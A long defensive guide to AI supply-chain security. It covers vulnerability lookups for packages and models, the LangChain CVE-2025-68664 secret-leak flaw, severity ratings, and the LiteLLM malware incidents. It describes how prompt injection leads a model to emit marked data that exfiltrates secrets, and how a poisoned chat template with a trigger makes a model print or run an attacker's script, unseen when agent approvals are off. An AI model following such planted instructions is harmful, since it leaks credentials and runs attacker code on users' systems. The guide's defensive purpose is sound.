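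The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, of harm or near-harm involving AI systems. It is useful for learning how a system's failure affected people or organisations. It may never record a password theft, because such thefts often stay private or are reported only as ordinary data breaches.

ATLAS is organised by technique and the AI Incident Database by event, so a reviewer can't expect to find a component in either by searching for its package version or model hash. Finding no entry doesn't show whether the component is safe.

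### Looking up a package

1. Take the exact name, version and file hash from the application's lock file. Include the packages that other packages installed, since a developer may never have heard of them.
2. Search OSV for each name and version. Search the name alone as well, because a record for another version may reveal that the whole package is an imitation.
3. Open every record that matches. Check whether OSV has withdrawn it, who contributed, how they classified the package and whether their accounts agree.
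4. Search GitHub's database with the filter "type:malware", then read the project's own security notices. These may contain corrections that the databases lack.
5. For a recent release, search for posts by security companies and open problem reports on the project's site.
6. Write down the date of the search and turn on malware alerts, because a record may appear or change later.

For an ordinary flaw, the reviewer can follow the CVE alias for more detail. The NVD is not a good place to start because it lists few malicious packages and no longer analyses every flaw.

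If a version has no record, nobody has successfully reported it to these databases yet. How much this means depends mainly on the release's age. Attackers uploaded the first malicious LiteLLM release at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The PYSEC record appeared about five and a half hours later, the first MAL report entered the collection eleven and a half hours after the upload, and GitHub's advisory followed the next afternoon. PyPI quarantined the releases before any of these records appeared. It counted more than 119,000 downloads while they were available, all at a time when a search of the three series would have found nothing.

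A search that finds no problems is more reassuring for a version that many people have used for months, since researchers have had time to examine it. It is weak evidence of safety for a rarely used package, which researchers may have overlooked, and it has almost no value for a company's private packages, which outsiders can't inspect.

### Looking up a model

1. Record the full repository name, including the account, together with the commit identifier and the hash of each file. A short name such as "privacy-filter" could refer to the original or to an imitation.
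2. Open the repository on the hub and check the scan result for every file. Look at the account's age and its other uploads, and note any that the hub has disabled.
3. Search the web for the account name, the full repository name and the hashes. Read the original post if a news article mentions one, because articles often leave out the hashes.
4. If the model is a conversion or a modified version, repeat the search for the repository it came from. A report about the source may apply to the copy.
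5. Search OSV for the software that will load the model, such as transformers or llama-cpp-python, and for any packages that the model's instructions tell users to install. These do have records, including the one for CVE-2024-34359.

Finding no record of a component says very little about whether it is safe, especially if the component is a model. Several databases would probably list a known malicious package release within days, but models have no equivalent databases, so a reviewer who searches under the wrong name can miss even a well-documented malicious model. The decision to use a model should therefore rest on its origin and on checks of its files, and the search should serve only to catch models that someone has already exposed.

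## Judging whether a known flaw can be exploited in one deployment

A database record shows that a package has a flaw, but not whether an attacker could use it in a particular application. CVE-2025-68664, an unintentional flaw in LangChain's base package, has a published severity of 9.3 out of 10. It could expose the keys held by a public chatbot but may do no harm in an overnight job running the same version, depending on what each application does with the model's replies.

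### How plain data could come back as a trusted object

Programs often save a conversation to continue it later. In LangChain, the functions dumps() and dumpd() convert messages and other objects into a storable form, and load() and loads() rebuild them. LangChain marks its own stored objects with a reserved key, "lc". When the loader finds this key, it rebuilds an object instead of returning plain data.

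Plain data can contain the same marker. The saving functions should have altered such data so that the loader would still treat it as plain, but in affected versions they left it unchanged. LangChain's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), identifies the model's replies as the most common way in. An attack of this kind has five steps:

1. An attacker writes text that will reach the model, perhaps in a chat message or on a web page that the application reads.
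2. The text leads the model to produce data containing the reserved marker, which ends up in the extra fields that accompany its reply.
3. The application saves the reply with the marker intact.
4. When the application loads the reply again, the loader finds the marker and builds a LangChain object from data the attacker chose.
5. If the data refers to a secret, the loader fills in the value of an environment variable, such as the key for the model provider.

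An attacker can reach a flaw in a legitimate framework through prompt injection, without needing access to the application's code or storage. A malicious model could produce the same data without any attacker in the conversation.

Cyata (2025), a company that sells security for AI agents, reported the flaw to LangChain and describes two ways an attacker could use it to leak a secret. The application may put the loaded object back into a conversation, where the attacker can read it. The attacker can also make the loader create an object that immediately contacts a web address, with the secret in the request. This works even if the attacker never sees a reply.

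Accounts differ on whether the flaw also lets an attacker run code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* describes code execution as a result of the flaw. Cyata looked for a way to run code but found none that worked through loading alone. The application would also have to use a prompt template the attacker supplied in Jinja2, the template language also used for chat templates. Cyata suspected a more direct method might exist, but until someone demonstrates one, theft of secrets is the better-supported risk.

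LangChain fixed the flaw in langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. These versions alter marked data when they save it. By default, their loader also builds fewer kinds of object, does not read secrets from the environment and blocks Jinja2 templates.

### Six questions to ask in order

If the answer to the first question is no, the flaw isn't present and the reviewer can stop. A "no" to a later question makes the upgrade less urgent, but a change to the application can change that answer to "yes".

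#### Is an affected version installed?

The flaw affects every version of langchain-core before 0.3.81, and versions 1.0.0 to 1.2.4. The reviewer should check the version on the running server or in its container image, because the developers' list of packages may not include langchain-core.

Some records omit some of the affected versions. As of 1 July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) lists only the versions before 0.3.81, while GitHub's advisory also lists a second range. A scanner that used only the OSV record would wrongly pass version 1.2.4. LangChain's JavaScript packages have a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665, so a company that uses LangChain in both Python and JavaScript needs to check for both flaws.

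#### Does the application call the flawed code?

The advisory lists twelve uses that can expose an application. Some are direct calls to the saving and loading functions, which a developer can find by searching the application's code. In others, LangChain makes those calls internally:

- RunnableWithMessageHistory, which keeps track of a conversation
- astream_log(), which reports a program's progress as it runs
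- version 1 of astream_events(), which does a similar job (version 2 is not vulnerable)
- some caches of model replies
- hub.pull, when it fetches untrusted items from LangChain's public hub.

This question and the next one together establish reachability, which means whether an attacker can make the flawed code run in a given application with input the attacker controls. Automated tools estimate reachability by mapping which functions call which others. They can miss a path if the program chooses a function only while running, for example from a settings file. They can also report a path that no attacker could use, such as a call that loads only a file the developers wrote.

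Cyata warns that a quick code review may not catch every way to reach this flaw, and advises users to upgrade before assuming they are safe. A team that uses a tool to search for vulnerable calls can test it by adding a call to astream_log() to a copy of the application. If the tool doesn't report that call, it may have missed others too.

#### Can an attacker influence the data?

The advisory warns developers not to trust saved data just because their own program saved it, since parts of it may come from the model. It names two fields in particular, "additional_kwargs" and "response_metadata", which an attacker can influence through prompt injection.

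The reviewer should list everyone whose text can reach the model. For example, if an internal assistant summarises customers' emails, any customer can influence its replies, even if only employees can type prompts into it. The reviewer should also ask who supplied the model.

#### Are the necessary settings on?

The loader reads environment variables only if the option secrets_from_env is on. The option was on by default in affected versions, so code that never sets it is exposed. It is off by default in the fixed versions, where the reviewer should look for code that turns it on.

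Turning the option off in an affected version stops the loader from reading secrets from the environment, but the loader can still build other objects that the attacker chose, some of which can contact the network or work with files. The setting is therefore a temporary measure until the team can upgrade.

#### Which secrets are within reach?

The reviewer lists the environment variables available to the program and what each one allows. A key limited to $20 a month on a test model matters much less than one that gives access to every customer's orders. An attacker has to name a variable to get its value, but the names are easy to guess when developers use the ones in the provider's instructions, as many do.

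Moving keys into a secrets manager, a service that stores passwords for programs, helps only if the application doesn't copy them back into environment variables when it starts.

#### What stands in the way?

A login may keep out strangers, and a firewall may block connections to unfamiliar addresses, but each gives only partial protection. For example, the firewall can stop a secret from leaving in a web request, but not in a chat reply.

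Such restrictions have blocked at least one real exploit attempt. In The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026), researchers at Unit 42 describe a hacker who used an AI agent to attack internet-connected systems. The agent tried to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a separate platform for building AI applications, but the target's restrictive settings prevented it. The agent then researched flaws in other software to find another way in. Restrictions may therefore give defenders time to fix a flaw, but the attacker may keep trying other routes.

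Answering all six questions can take longer than upgrading. According to the advisory, most users can upgrade without changing their code, but applications that load their own classes, use Jinja2 templates or depend on secrets from the environment may need changes. The questions are most useful when a team has many findings to prioritize, can't upgrade immediately, or needs to know whether an attacker could have taken its keys before the upgrade.

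### What the public ratings measure

#### CVSS: how severe the flaw could be

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score reflects how hard an attack is and how much damage it could do, but not the circumstances of any one organisation. Cisco Talos cautions that the score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, not risk.

GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists two CVSS scores for the flaw, 9.3 ("critical") from GitHub and 8.2 ("high") from the NVD. GitHub and the NVD disagree only about scope, which is whether an attack can affect systems outside the flawed component's control. GitHub's choice is easy to defend, because a stolen key may give access to a database or a cloud account. If a company had a rule to fix critical flaws within a day and high ones within a month, its deadline would depend on which score it used.

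#### EPSS: how likely attacks are

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. GitHub (2024) also shows each score's percentile, which is the share of other flaws that are less likely to be exploited.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gave the flaw a score of 1.94% in mid-June 2026, at the 83.5th percentile. Attacks were unlikely in any one month, but more likely than for most flaws. The score covers attacks anywhere in the world, so it does not measure the chance that an attacker will break into one company's chatbot.

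A database entry, *CVE-2025-68664*, had shown 2.26% at the start of June. The fall may reflect the new version of the EPSS model released on 15 June rather than a loss of interest among attackers. Empirical Security, which helped create EPSS and sells services based on it, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that the new version was 23% better at ranking exploited flaws above the rest. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-68664* lists a score of 0.0, which suggests that some sites' data is old or missing. EPSS scores change daily, so a reviewer should get the current one from FIRST, which publishes them.

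#### CISA's list: whether attacks are known

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that CISA has evidence attackers have used. US federal civilian agencies must fix these flaws by a set date. When CISA added a Langflow flaw in August 2026, it gave agencies two days to fix it.

CVEFeed counted no langchain-core flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws in March 2026. Later news reports of additions mention related software, such as eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), which names LiteLLM but not LangChain. These reports do not cover every addition, so the reviewer should search CISA's list for the CVE number.

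A flaw that isn't on CISA's list may still be under attack. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that 275 internet addresses sent requests matching an attack on another Langflow flaw between 19 and 31 August. That flaw was not on the list as of 27 August. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, and it counted attempts, not successful break-ins.

Attacks can also begin before any list or score reflects them. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that attackers tried to exploit a Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its advisory. According to the security company Sysdig, nobody had published working attack code, so the attackers must have developed their own from the description. Attackers would not need to do this for CVE-2025-68664, because Exploit Intel lists a working public demonstration.

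#### SSVC: how soon to act

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that leads to an action instead of a score. CISA's version has four outcomes, from "Track", which means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, to "Act", which means fixing it as soon as possible.

CISA answered three of the questions for CVE-2025-68664 on 24 December 2025. It found that the attack had been publicly demonstrated, could be automated, and would give attackers partial control of the software. Each organisation then has to judge how much an attack would harm its own work and the public. It should also check whether evidence of real attacks has appeared since then, because that would make the flaw more urgent.

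#### VEX: whether the flaw affects one product

Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a format for stating whether a known flaw affects a particular product. The supplier marks the product as "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation", and must give a reason for "not affected". A scanner that reads VEX statements can stop reporting flaws that do not affect the product.

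A VEX statement records the supplier's conclusion but does not test it. A reviewer should check that the statement covers the version in use and that the supplier's reason matches how the organisation has set up the product.

| Rating | Question | Answer for CVE-2025-68664 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe could the flaw be? | 9.3 (GitHub) or 8.2 (NVD) |
| EPSS | How likely is anyone to exploit it within 30 days? | 1.94% in mid-June 2026 |
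| CISA's list | Does CISA know of attacks? | No langchain-core flaw listed in March 2026 |
| SSVC | How soon should this organisation act? | Depends partly on the organisation |
| VEX | Does the flaw affect this product? | Depends on the product |

### How a 9.3 becomes a 4.2

CVSS lets an organisation recalculate a score for its own circumstances. Suppose a company has an internal assistant that only logged-in staff can use. The attack works only during occasional maintenance, when an administrator turns on a logging feature. The assistant reads no outside text, and its only secret is a key to a test service that holds nothing sensitive and has no access to other systems.

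Version 3.1 of CVSS gives each answer a numerical weight:

| Factor | Published score | Internal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attack route | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | High (0.44) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | Low (0.62) |
| Action needed from another user | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | Low (0.22) |
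| Loss of integrity | Low (0.22) | Low (0.22) |
| Loss of availability | None (0) | None (0) |

Integrity here means protection against unauthorised changes. The calculation for the internal assistant has four steps:

1. Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.3916
2. Impact = 6.42 × 0.3916 = 2.51
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62
4. Score = 2.51 + 1.62 = 4.13, which CVSS always rounds up, giving 4.2.

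The published score uses a different impact formula because its scope is "changed". With a combined loss of 0.6568, the impact is 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)<sup>15</sup> = 4.72. When the scope is changed, CVSS adds the impact to the exploitability, which is 3.89 here, and multiplies the sum by 1.08. The result is 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

Changing one factor at a time shows where the difference comes from. Leaving the scope unchanged lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.2, the NVD's figure. The harder attack then lowers it to 6.5, requiring a login to 5.9, and the less valuable secret to 4.2. The size of each drop depends partly on the order in which the factors are changed.

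Every reduction in the score needs evidence. If the assistant began to read customers' emails, an attacker could send hostile text without an account, so the login would no longer justify a lower score. Replacing the test key with one for the customer database would return the loss of confidentiality to "high". An attack that needs several tries is not "high complexity" if the attacker can repeat it.

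### Two applications with the same version

Suppose a shop runs two programs, both with langchain-core 1.2.4. One is a public chatbot that uses RunnableWithMessageHistory to save and reload conversations. The other summarises customer reviews overnight and writes the summaries to a spreadsheet. It also uses dumps() to archive the model's full replies, but nothing ever loads them.

| Question | Public chatbot | Overnight job |
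|---|---|---|
| Affected version? | Yes | Yes |
| Calls the flawed code? | Yes, saves and reloads | Saves but never reloads |
| Attacker can influence the data? | Yes, any visitor | Yes, anyone who writes a review |
| Settings on? | Yes, by default | No effect without loading |
| Secrets within reach? | Keys for the model, orders and email | None through this flaw |
| Barriers? | None | No loading step |
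| Decision | Upgrade immediately | Upgrade at the next routine update |

#### The chatbot

Anyone on the internet can send the chatbot a message, and the keys in its environment give access to other systems, so the shop has no reason to lower the published score. The EPSS score of about 2% is not a good reason to wait either, because attack code is public and the upgrade is simple.

If the shop can't upgrade that day, it should stop the chatbot from reloading old conversations and remove any keys it doesn't need. After the upgrade, it should replace the remaining keys, because an attacker who copied one earlier could still use it. The shop should also check what each key was used for while the affected version was running. Access to the order database from an unfamiliar address would be a stronger sign of theft than anything in the chat records, since an attacker's message might look like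 an ordinary question.

#### The overnight job

A hostile review could put marked data into the archive, but the job never turns this data back into an object. The attack therefore never reaches any secret, even though the same keys may be in the job's environment.

If the shop supplied this job to other companies, it could issue a VEX statement marking the job "not affected". The standard reason "vulnerable code not in execute path" would be inaccurate, because the job does run the flawed saving function. VEX also allows a written explanation, so the shop could say that the job never loads the saved data.

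The conclusion could change even if the job does not. Six months later, a developer might write a program that loads the archive to study old replies. Upgrading the job does not rewrite files already saved, so the archive would still contain marked data from the old version. The new program should use a patched version of langchain-core, keep secrets_from_env off and allow the loader to build only the objects it needs. The shop should record this condition next to its decision, where the developer will find it.

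### A 2026 flaw with different answers

In 2026 LangChain fixed another flaw in the same package, CVE-2026-40087, which involves prompt templates. These are texts with blanks that a program fills in before sending them to a model. CVELogic's *langchain langchain_core CVE Vulnerabilities* reports that some types of template did not fully check what a blank could refer to. A template might therefore read internal details of an object when the developer meant to insert only a name or a date. The fixed versions are 0.3.84 and 1.2.28, so a team that upgraded to 1.2.5 for the earlier flaw needs to upgrade again.

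A similar flaw from 2025, CVE-2025-65106, affected only applications that accept whole templates from untrusted people, according to CVELogic's *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates* (2025). People who could only fill in a template's blanks could not exploit it. The 2026 flaw involves gaps in the same kind of check, so the reviewer should find out who writes the templates.

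In the shop's chatbot, the developers wrote the template and visitors supply only their messages, so the 2026 flaw is probably not exploitable there. If the shop let outside sellers write their own templates for summarising reviews, the overnight job would be the greater concern, even though it never reloads its data. The information at risk would be whatever is in the objects that the job passes to the template, which may not include the job's environment variables.

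A measure that protects against one flaw may not help with another. In March 2026, TechRadar's *LangChain framework hit by several worrying security issues* described three flaws in LangChain and LangGraph. One exposed files, another secrets and the third conversation histories. If the shop had moved its keys from environment variables into a file after learning of CVE-2025-68664, the flaw that exposed files might have put those keys at risk again.

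## Judging whether a malicious component ran, and what it could reach

A severity score matters much less for a malicious component than for a flaw in a legitimate package, because the component already contains the attacker's code or instructions, while the flaw does harm only if an attacker can reach it. The same credential stealer might find nothing on a student's laptop but every production key on a company's build server. The reviewer needs to establish whether anyone in the organisation fetched the component, whether its payload ran, and what the payload could read or do when it ran.

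### Finding where the component was installed

The search is much quicker if the organisation already keeps an inventory of its AI components. For each component, the inventory should give an identifier exact enough to match against a report:

| Component | What to record | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Exact version and file hash | Lock files, container images, build logs |
| Container image | Hash of the whole image | Image registry, server records |
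| Model | Full repository name, commit identifier, file hashes | Download settings, copies stored on servers |
| Plugin or skill | Version and a saved copy of its text | The agent's plugin folder |
| Remote tool server | Address and a dated copy of its tool list | The agent's settings |

It should also list the account each component runs under and the credentials and tools available to it.

Lock files alone are not enough to establish whether a malicious package was installed. A developer may have installed one by hand, or an automated build may have fetched one onto a temporary machine that no longer exists. In that case, the build's log may be the only remaining record.

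A company can also have LiteLLM without having chosen it, because other tools it uses depend on it. SOCRadar, which sells threat monitoring, lists DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI, OpenHands and Arize Phoenix among these tools in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, the company whose crash exposed the March attack, counts 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM. Of these, 2,054 (88%) allowed at least one of the malicious versions. The count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package, so the exposure was wider.

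### Matching the exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a malicious release could be downloaded. For the March attack, sources disagree about when it closed. FutureSearch gives 11:25 UTC, PyPI's figures imply 13:11, and NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives 13:38. Reviewers should use the latest credible time. Checking a few extra builds takes little effort, so LiteLLM's 16:00 cutoff is sensible.

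One attack can have several exposure windows. In October, LiteLLM's malicious container images stayed available almost an hour longer than the malicious PyPI package. Help Net Security reports that the images carried the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" as well as the version number. A server set to fetch "latest" at 14:00 UTC, after PyPI had quarantined the package, would still have received the malware, even if its settings did not specify version 1.107.0.

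LiteLLM published two scripts from outside contributors that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the March versions. By default, they search from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC on the current day, so someone who changes only the date will miss the last 27 minutes before the quarantine. They also skip any log they can't retrieve, so "No matches found" may appear only because the build service has deleted its old logs.

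### Deciding whether the payload ran

A malicious component may have done no harm if nobody ran it. The reviewer has to know which event starts the payload, then look for signs of that event.

| Component | What starts the payload |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | A program imports the proxy module |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0, agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | Python starts |
| mistralai 2.4.6, from the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign | A program imports the package |
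| Malicious pickle file | A program loads the model |
| Altered chat template | The template runs, and any trigger it needs is present |

A developer who used LiteLLM 1.82.7 only to send questions to a model, without importing the proxy, probably did not run the payload. FutureSearch assumes that every pip installation of 1.82.8 ran it. This is the right working assumption, because the payload in 1.82.8 ran when Python started, and few people install a Python package without starting Python afterwards.

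The reviewer then looks for traces. For the March attack, these include:

- the startup hook litellm_init.pth, both among the installed packages and in the package manager's stored downloads
- a program called sysmon.py and a background service that keeps it running
- connections to models.litellm.cloud or checkmarx.zone, which LiteLLM says do not belong to it
- repositories named "tpcp-docs" or "docs-tpcp" in the organisation's own GitHub account
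- unexpected containers with full system privileges in a Kubernetes cluster.

According to SOCRadar, the malware created public GitHub repositories when it couldn't send the stolen data out directly. The secrets could therefore be on the victim's own GitHub page, in repositories that are easy to overlook.

The reviewer should look for the files by other means before using pip to check the installed version, because if that version is 1.82.8, running pip would run the payload again. LiteLLM, SOCRadar and FutureSearch all suggest the pip check.

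Traces can confirm that the payload ran, but a lack of traces doesn't prove that it didn't. Version 1.82.7 had no startup hook, temporary build machines are deleted along with their files, and many organisations keep no record of outgoing connections. If a machine had a malicious version and the event that starts the payload probably occurred, the reviewer should assume it ran.

Comet, which makes tools for AI developers, reports in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* that it scanned every Python environment on the computers of its engineers, product managers and solutions engineers. The newest LiteLLM version it found was 1.82.4, which was clean. Comet replaced its potentially exposed build credentials within hours, without waiting for the investigation to finish. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the scan's result, but replacing the credentials early was sound, because replacing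 a key unnecessarily does far less harm than leaving a stolen one in use.

### Listing what the payload could reach

The reviewer next lists everything the payload could have read. Besides environment variables, code can normally read any file that its user account can open. On a cloud server, it may also be able to request credentials from the provider's internal metadata service. SOCRadar reports that the March malware did this. It also read secrets from the memory of GitHub's build processes, including values that GitHub hides in its logs, so hiding a secret in a log doesn't protect it from code running in the same build.

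The list shouldn't be limited to keys for AI services. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations from the wider campaign and found OpenAI keys for 157 of them, Amazon cloud keys for 321 and private keys for 481. Login tokens for websites and other services were the most common, found for 1,001 organisations.

Credentials for publishing software need urgent attention because an attacker can use them to spread the attack through the victim's own software. If the payload could read such a credential, the organisation should check its own packages and images for releases it didn't make.

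Hidden instructions require a different list of what to check, because a model that follows a malicious template may never receive a password but can use any tool the application gives it. If the shop's assistant can search orders and send email, the reviewer should look through the orders it opened and the messages it sent. Replacing the mail password would not show what had already been sent, or stop the same model from sending more with the new password.

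### Rebuilding and replacing credentials

Going back to an earlier version of LiteLLM is not enough, because the March malware installed a second program outside the package, and that program could keep running. The attackers would also keep whatever they had copied. SOCRadar's latest record of stolen data dates from 20:09 UTC on 24 March, almost seven hours after PyPI quarantined the package. SOCRadar attributes this to malware still running on infected machines, although stored copies of the package could also explain it.

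An earlier version can also have flaws of its own. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to install 1.82.6 or earlier until it had a verified newer release. Version 1.82.6 was free of malware, but LiteLLM later announced that every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6, had a database flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in the code that checks users' keys.

The safest course is to disconnect the machine, save any evidence the investigators need, rebuild from a clean image, and then replace the credentials from a different computer. Replacing them on the infected machine may let the malware copy the new ones too.

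Replacing a credential also means cancelling the old one, or an attacker can keep access, as happened before the LiteLLM attack. In late February 2026 an attacker took a powerful access token from the Trivy scanner project. According to SOCRadar, Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials on 1 March but not all at once, and the attacker may have seen the new ones. The group behind the LiteLLM attack used the access that survived to publish the malicious Trivy release.

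#### Systems that can request new tokens

If a build system can request short-lived cloud tokens, malware on it can request them too, as the malicious agent-framework releases tried to do. In Help Net Security's report on that attack, Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells managed development environments, argues that such a system is itself a credential. Changing the stored passwords doesn't stop the system from requesting another token.

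StepSecurity, a build security company, also warned that replacing stored secrets doesn't cancel tokens the provider has already issued. An organisation affected by this kind of malware therefore has more to do:

1. Disconnect the build machine so that the malware can't request more tokens.
2. Search the cloud provider's records for tokens issued after the infection and for anything done with them.
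3. End those sessions if the provider allows it, or block what they can do until they expire.
4. Check which build jobs the provider trusts, and reduce what each may do before allowing new builds.

Short-lived credentials are still safer than permanent ones. Paulsen advises that build credentials expire within an hour. In the October LiteLLM attack, about four and a half hours passed before the attacker began testing stolen Amazon credentials, so a one-hour credential would already have expired. Future attackers may test credentials sooner, because they can automate the test.

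### What 119,000 downloads can show

Comparing PyPI's count of malicious LiteLLM downloads in March with the package's normal traffic gives a rough idea of how many installations take whatever version is newest:

1. 119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes = about 783 a minute.
2. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, by PyPI's estimate.
3. 783 ÷ 1,700 = 46%.

Nearly half of all installations therefore seem to have fetched the newest version without a pin (a setting that fixes the version). PyPI estimates 40% to 50%. The uncertainty comes mainly from the normal rate, which PyPI derived from 15 to 20 million installations a week. The unpinned share would be 53% at 15 million and 39% at 20 million. The attack also happened on a Tuesday, when automated builds are probably busier than the weekly average, so the real share may be nearer the bottom of the range.

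FutureSearch used public download logs for a shorter period and found 46,996 malicious downloads in the first 46 minutes, about 1,022 a minute or 60% of the normal rate. Both counts indicate that a large share of installations had no protection, but they don't establish the exact share.

FutureSearch also treats the 23,142 pip downloads it counted for version 1.82.8 as 23,142 infected environments, but downloads are a poor measure of the number of machines. PyPI Stats' download page for *pydantic-ai-litellm* notes that such counts may include automated builds and mirrors, which are sites that copy packages from PyPI. If one company ran 40 builds during the window and each fetched LiteLLM again, PyPI would count 40 downloads, although all 40 builds might expose the same five keys. PyPI would count only one download if another company copied the package to an internal mirror and installed it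 from there on 200 laptops.

By FutureSearch's count, the downloads also include 14,532 copies of version 1.82.7, many of which may never have run their payload. The 119,000 figure is good evidence of how quickly a malicious release can spread, but it isn't an estimate of the number of victims.

### What a cooldown and a lock file would have prevented

A cooldown makes a package installer ignore releases published within a set period, such as the three days PyPI suggests. The setting is called "exclude-newer" in uv and "uploaded-prior-to" in pip. PyPI recommends setting it for the whole computer so that it covers every installation, including dependencies.

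A three-day cooldown would have skipped the malicious releases of LiteLLM, agent-framework and telnyx, because PyPI quarantined each one within four hours of its release.

A lock file with hashes would have protected any application whose developers had last updated the file before the attack. FutureSearch points out that a library's lock file doesn't protect people who install the library, because they get the versions its requirements allow. For example, the developer of a library called "shop-tools" may build it safely with a lock file, but everyone who installs it on the morning of the attack still receives the malicious LiteLLM.

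The two measures cover different gaps:

| Situation | Three-day cooldown | Lock file with hashes |
|---|---|---|
| New installation during the March window | Chooses an older release | Installs the recorded release |
| Developer updates the lock file during the window | Keeps the malicious release out | Records the malicious release |
| Nobody notices the malware for a week | Fails after three days | Works until someone updates it |
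| Server fetches the container image labelled "latest" | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A cooldown works only if somebody finds the malware while others wait. SOCRadar notes that the March stealer could have run unnoticed for much longer if it hadn't crashed machines. Security companies scan new packages without waiting for victims, so detection wouldn't stop if everyone adopted a cooldown, but they might not find the malware within three days.

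Package cooldowns don't cover model downloads either. An organisation could apply the same rule by hand, but three days might be too short, because Düzgün's scan found Mir2k's models four days after the account began uploading them.

#### When a fix is urgent

Waiting to install a new release is risky when it fixes a serious flaw. Attackers tried to exploit a Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its advisory, so a company that waited the full three days would have been exposed for another 52 hours.

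PyPI therefore recommends pairing a cooldown with vulnerability scanning. The update services Dependabot and Renovate skip the cooldown for security fixes by default, and a developer can override it for a single installation. The override should name an exact version, and someone should inspect that version before installing it because it has had no waiting period.

LiteLLM plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. It argues that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a published fix into an attack. Organisations with access to the registry can upgrade before attackers see the fix. Everyone else gets the fix later, so the plan helps them only if nobody discovers the flaw in the meantime.

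### How many organisations were exposed

The August claims about the March attack are based on stolen files that security companies matched to their owners. Hudson Rock counted 2,488 corporate domains from an archive of 433,909 files. Its researchers matched 118,829 records of automated builds to those domains, according to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, published on the company's own site.

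The matching can go wrong. In one case, the email address in a build record belonged to SiriusXM, but the server names showed the build ran at AdsWizz, a subsidiary. Many other files contained working passwords but nothing to identify their owner. The count can therefore include the wrong organisations and miss others that lost secrets.

According to Cyber Security News, Hudson Rock says the data shows exposed build secrets, not a completed intrusion at every organisation. CloudSEK, which reported a similar total, made the same point in ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*.

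The dates of the thefts are a more basic problem with attributing all these cases to LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 organisations' records and found that 2,085 of them (95%) had data stolen before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM packages first appeared. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious version of Trivy. Most of these organisations must therefore have first lost data another way, most likely through Trivy. This conflicts with Hudson Rock's claim that the attackers collected the data wherever someone ran the malicious LiteLLM package.

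The number of organisations affected by the LiteLLM attack may differ from the 103 in SOCRadar's analysis, because some of the 2,085 may have installed LiteLLM later and some of the 103 may have been using Trivy. SOCRadar also rated only 56% of its matches as high confidence. One of these, Volkswagen, had 2,242 build records in the data but no exposed secrets.

All three companies appear to have studied data from the same theft, so their similar totals are weaker confirmation than they seem. Hudson Rock also has a commercial interest in the archive because it offers customers access to it. The best evidence of harm comes from CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity service, and the security company Sophos, as reported by SOCRadar. CERT-EU assessed that attackers used the Trivy stage to enter a European Commission cloud account and copy about 92 gigabytes of data. Sophos confirmed at least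 one ransomware attack that used credentials from the campaign.

A match in the archive is a good reason for an organisation to replace its credentials and search its records from 19 March rather than 24 March. An organisation whose domain doesn't appear isn't necessarily safe, because so many of the files have no known owner.

### One poisoned model in three settings

What a malicious template's payload can do depends heavily on the software around the model. Düzgün found both main designs in real files. Mir2k's template made the model print a command for the user to run, while timdedid's contained instructions for an agent to run one itself.

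Suppose a shop's staff download a model whose template contains an instruction to fetch and run a script whenever a message includes "What is". One employee uses the model in a chat window. A second uses it in a coding agent that asks for approval before running each command, and a third uses the same agent with approval requests turned off.

| | Chat window | Agent that asks | Agent that does not ask |
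|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message contains the trigger | Required | Required | Required |
| The model follows the instruction | Prints the command | Requests the command | Runs the command |
| A person has to act | Copies and runs it | Approves it | No |
| The script runs with the access of | The employee's account | The agent's account | The agent's account |
| Last chance for a person to stop it | Before running the command | Before approving it | None |

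Checking the template before use or supplying a reviewed template from a separate file would stop the attack in all three settings. The other controls depend on the setting.

#### The chat window

The model can only display text, so the attacker has to persuade the employee to open another program, paste the command and run it. Staff who know never to run commands from a chat reply would stop the attack at this step. The shop can also block unknown scripts on staff computers, which protects employees who forget.

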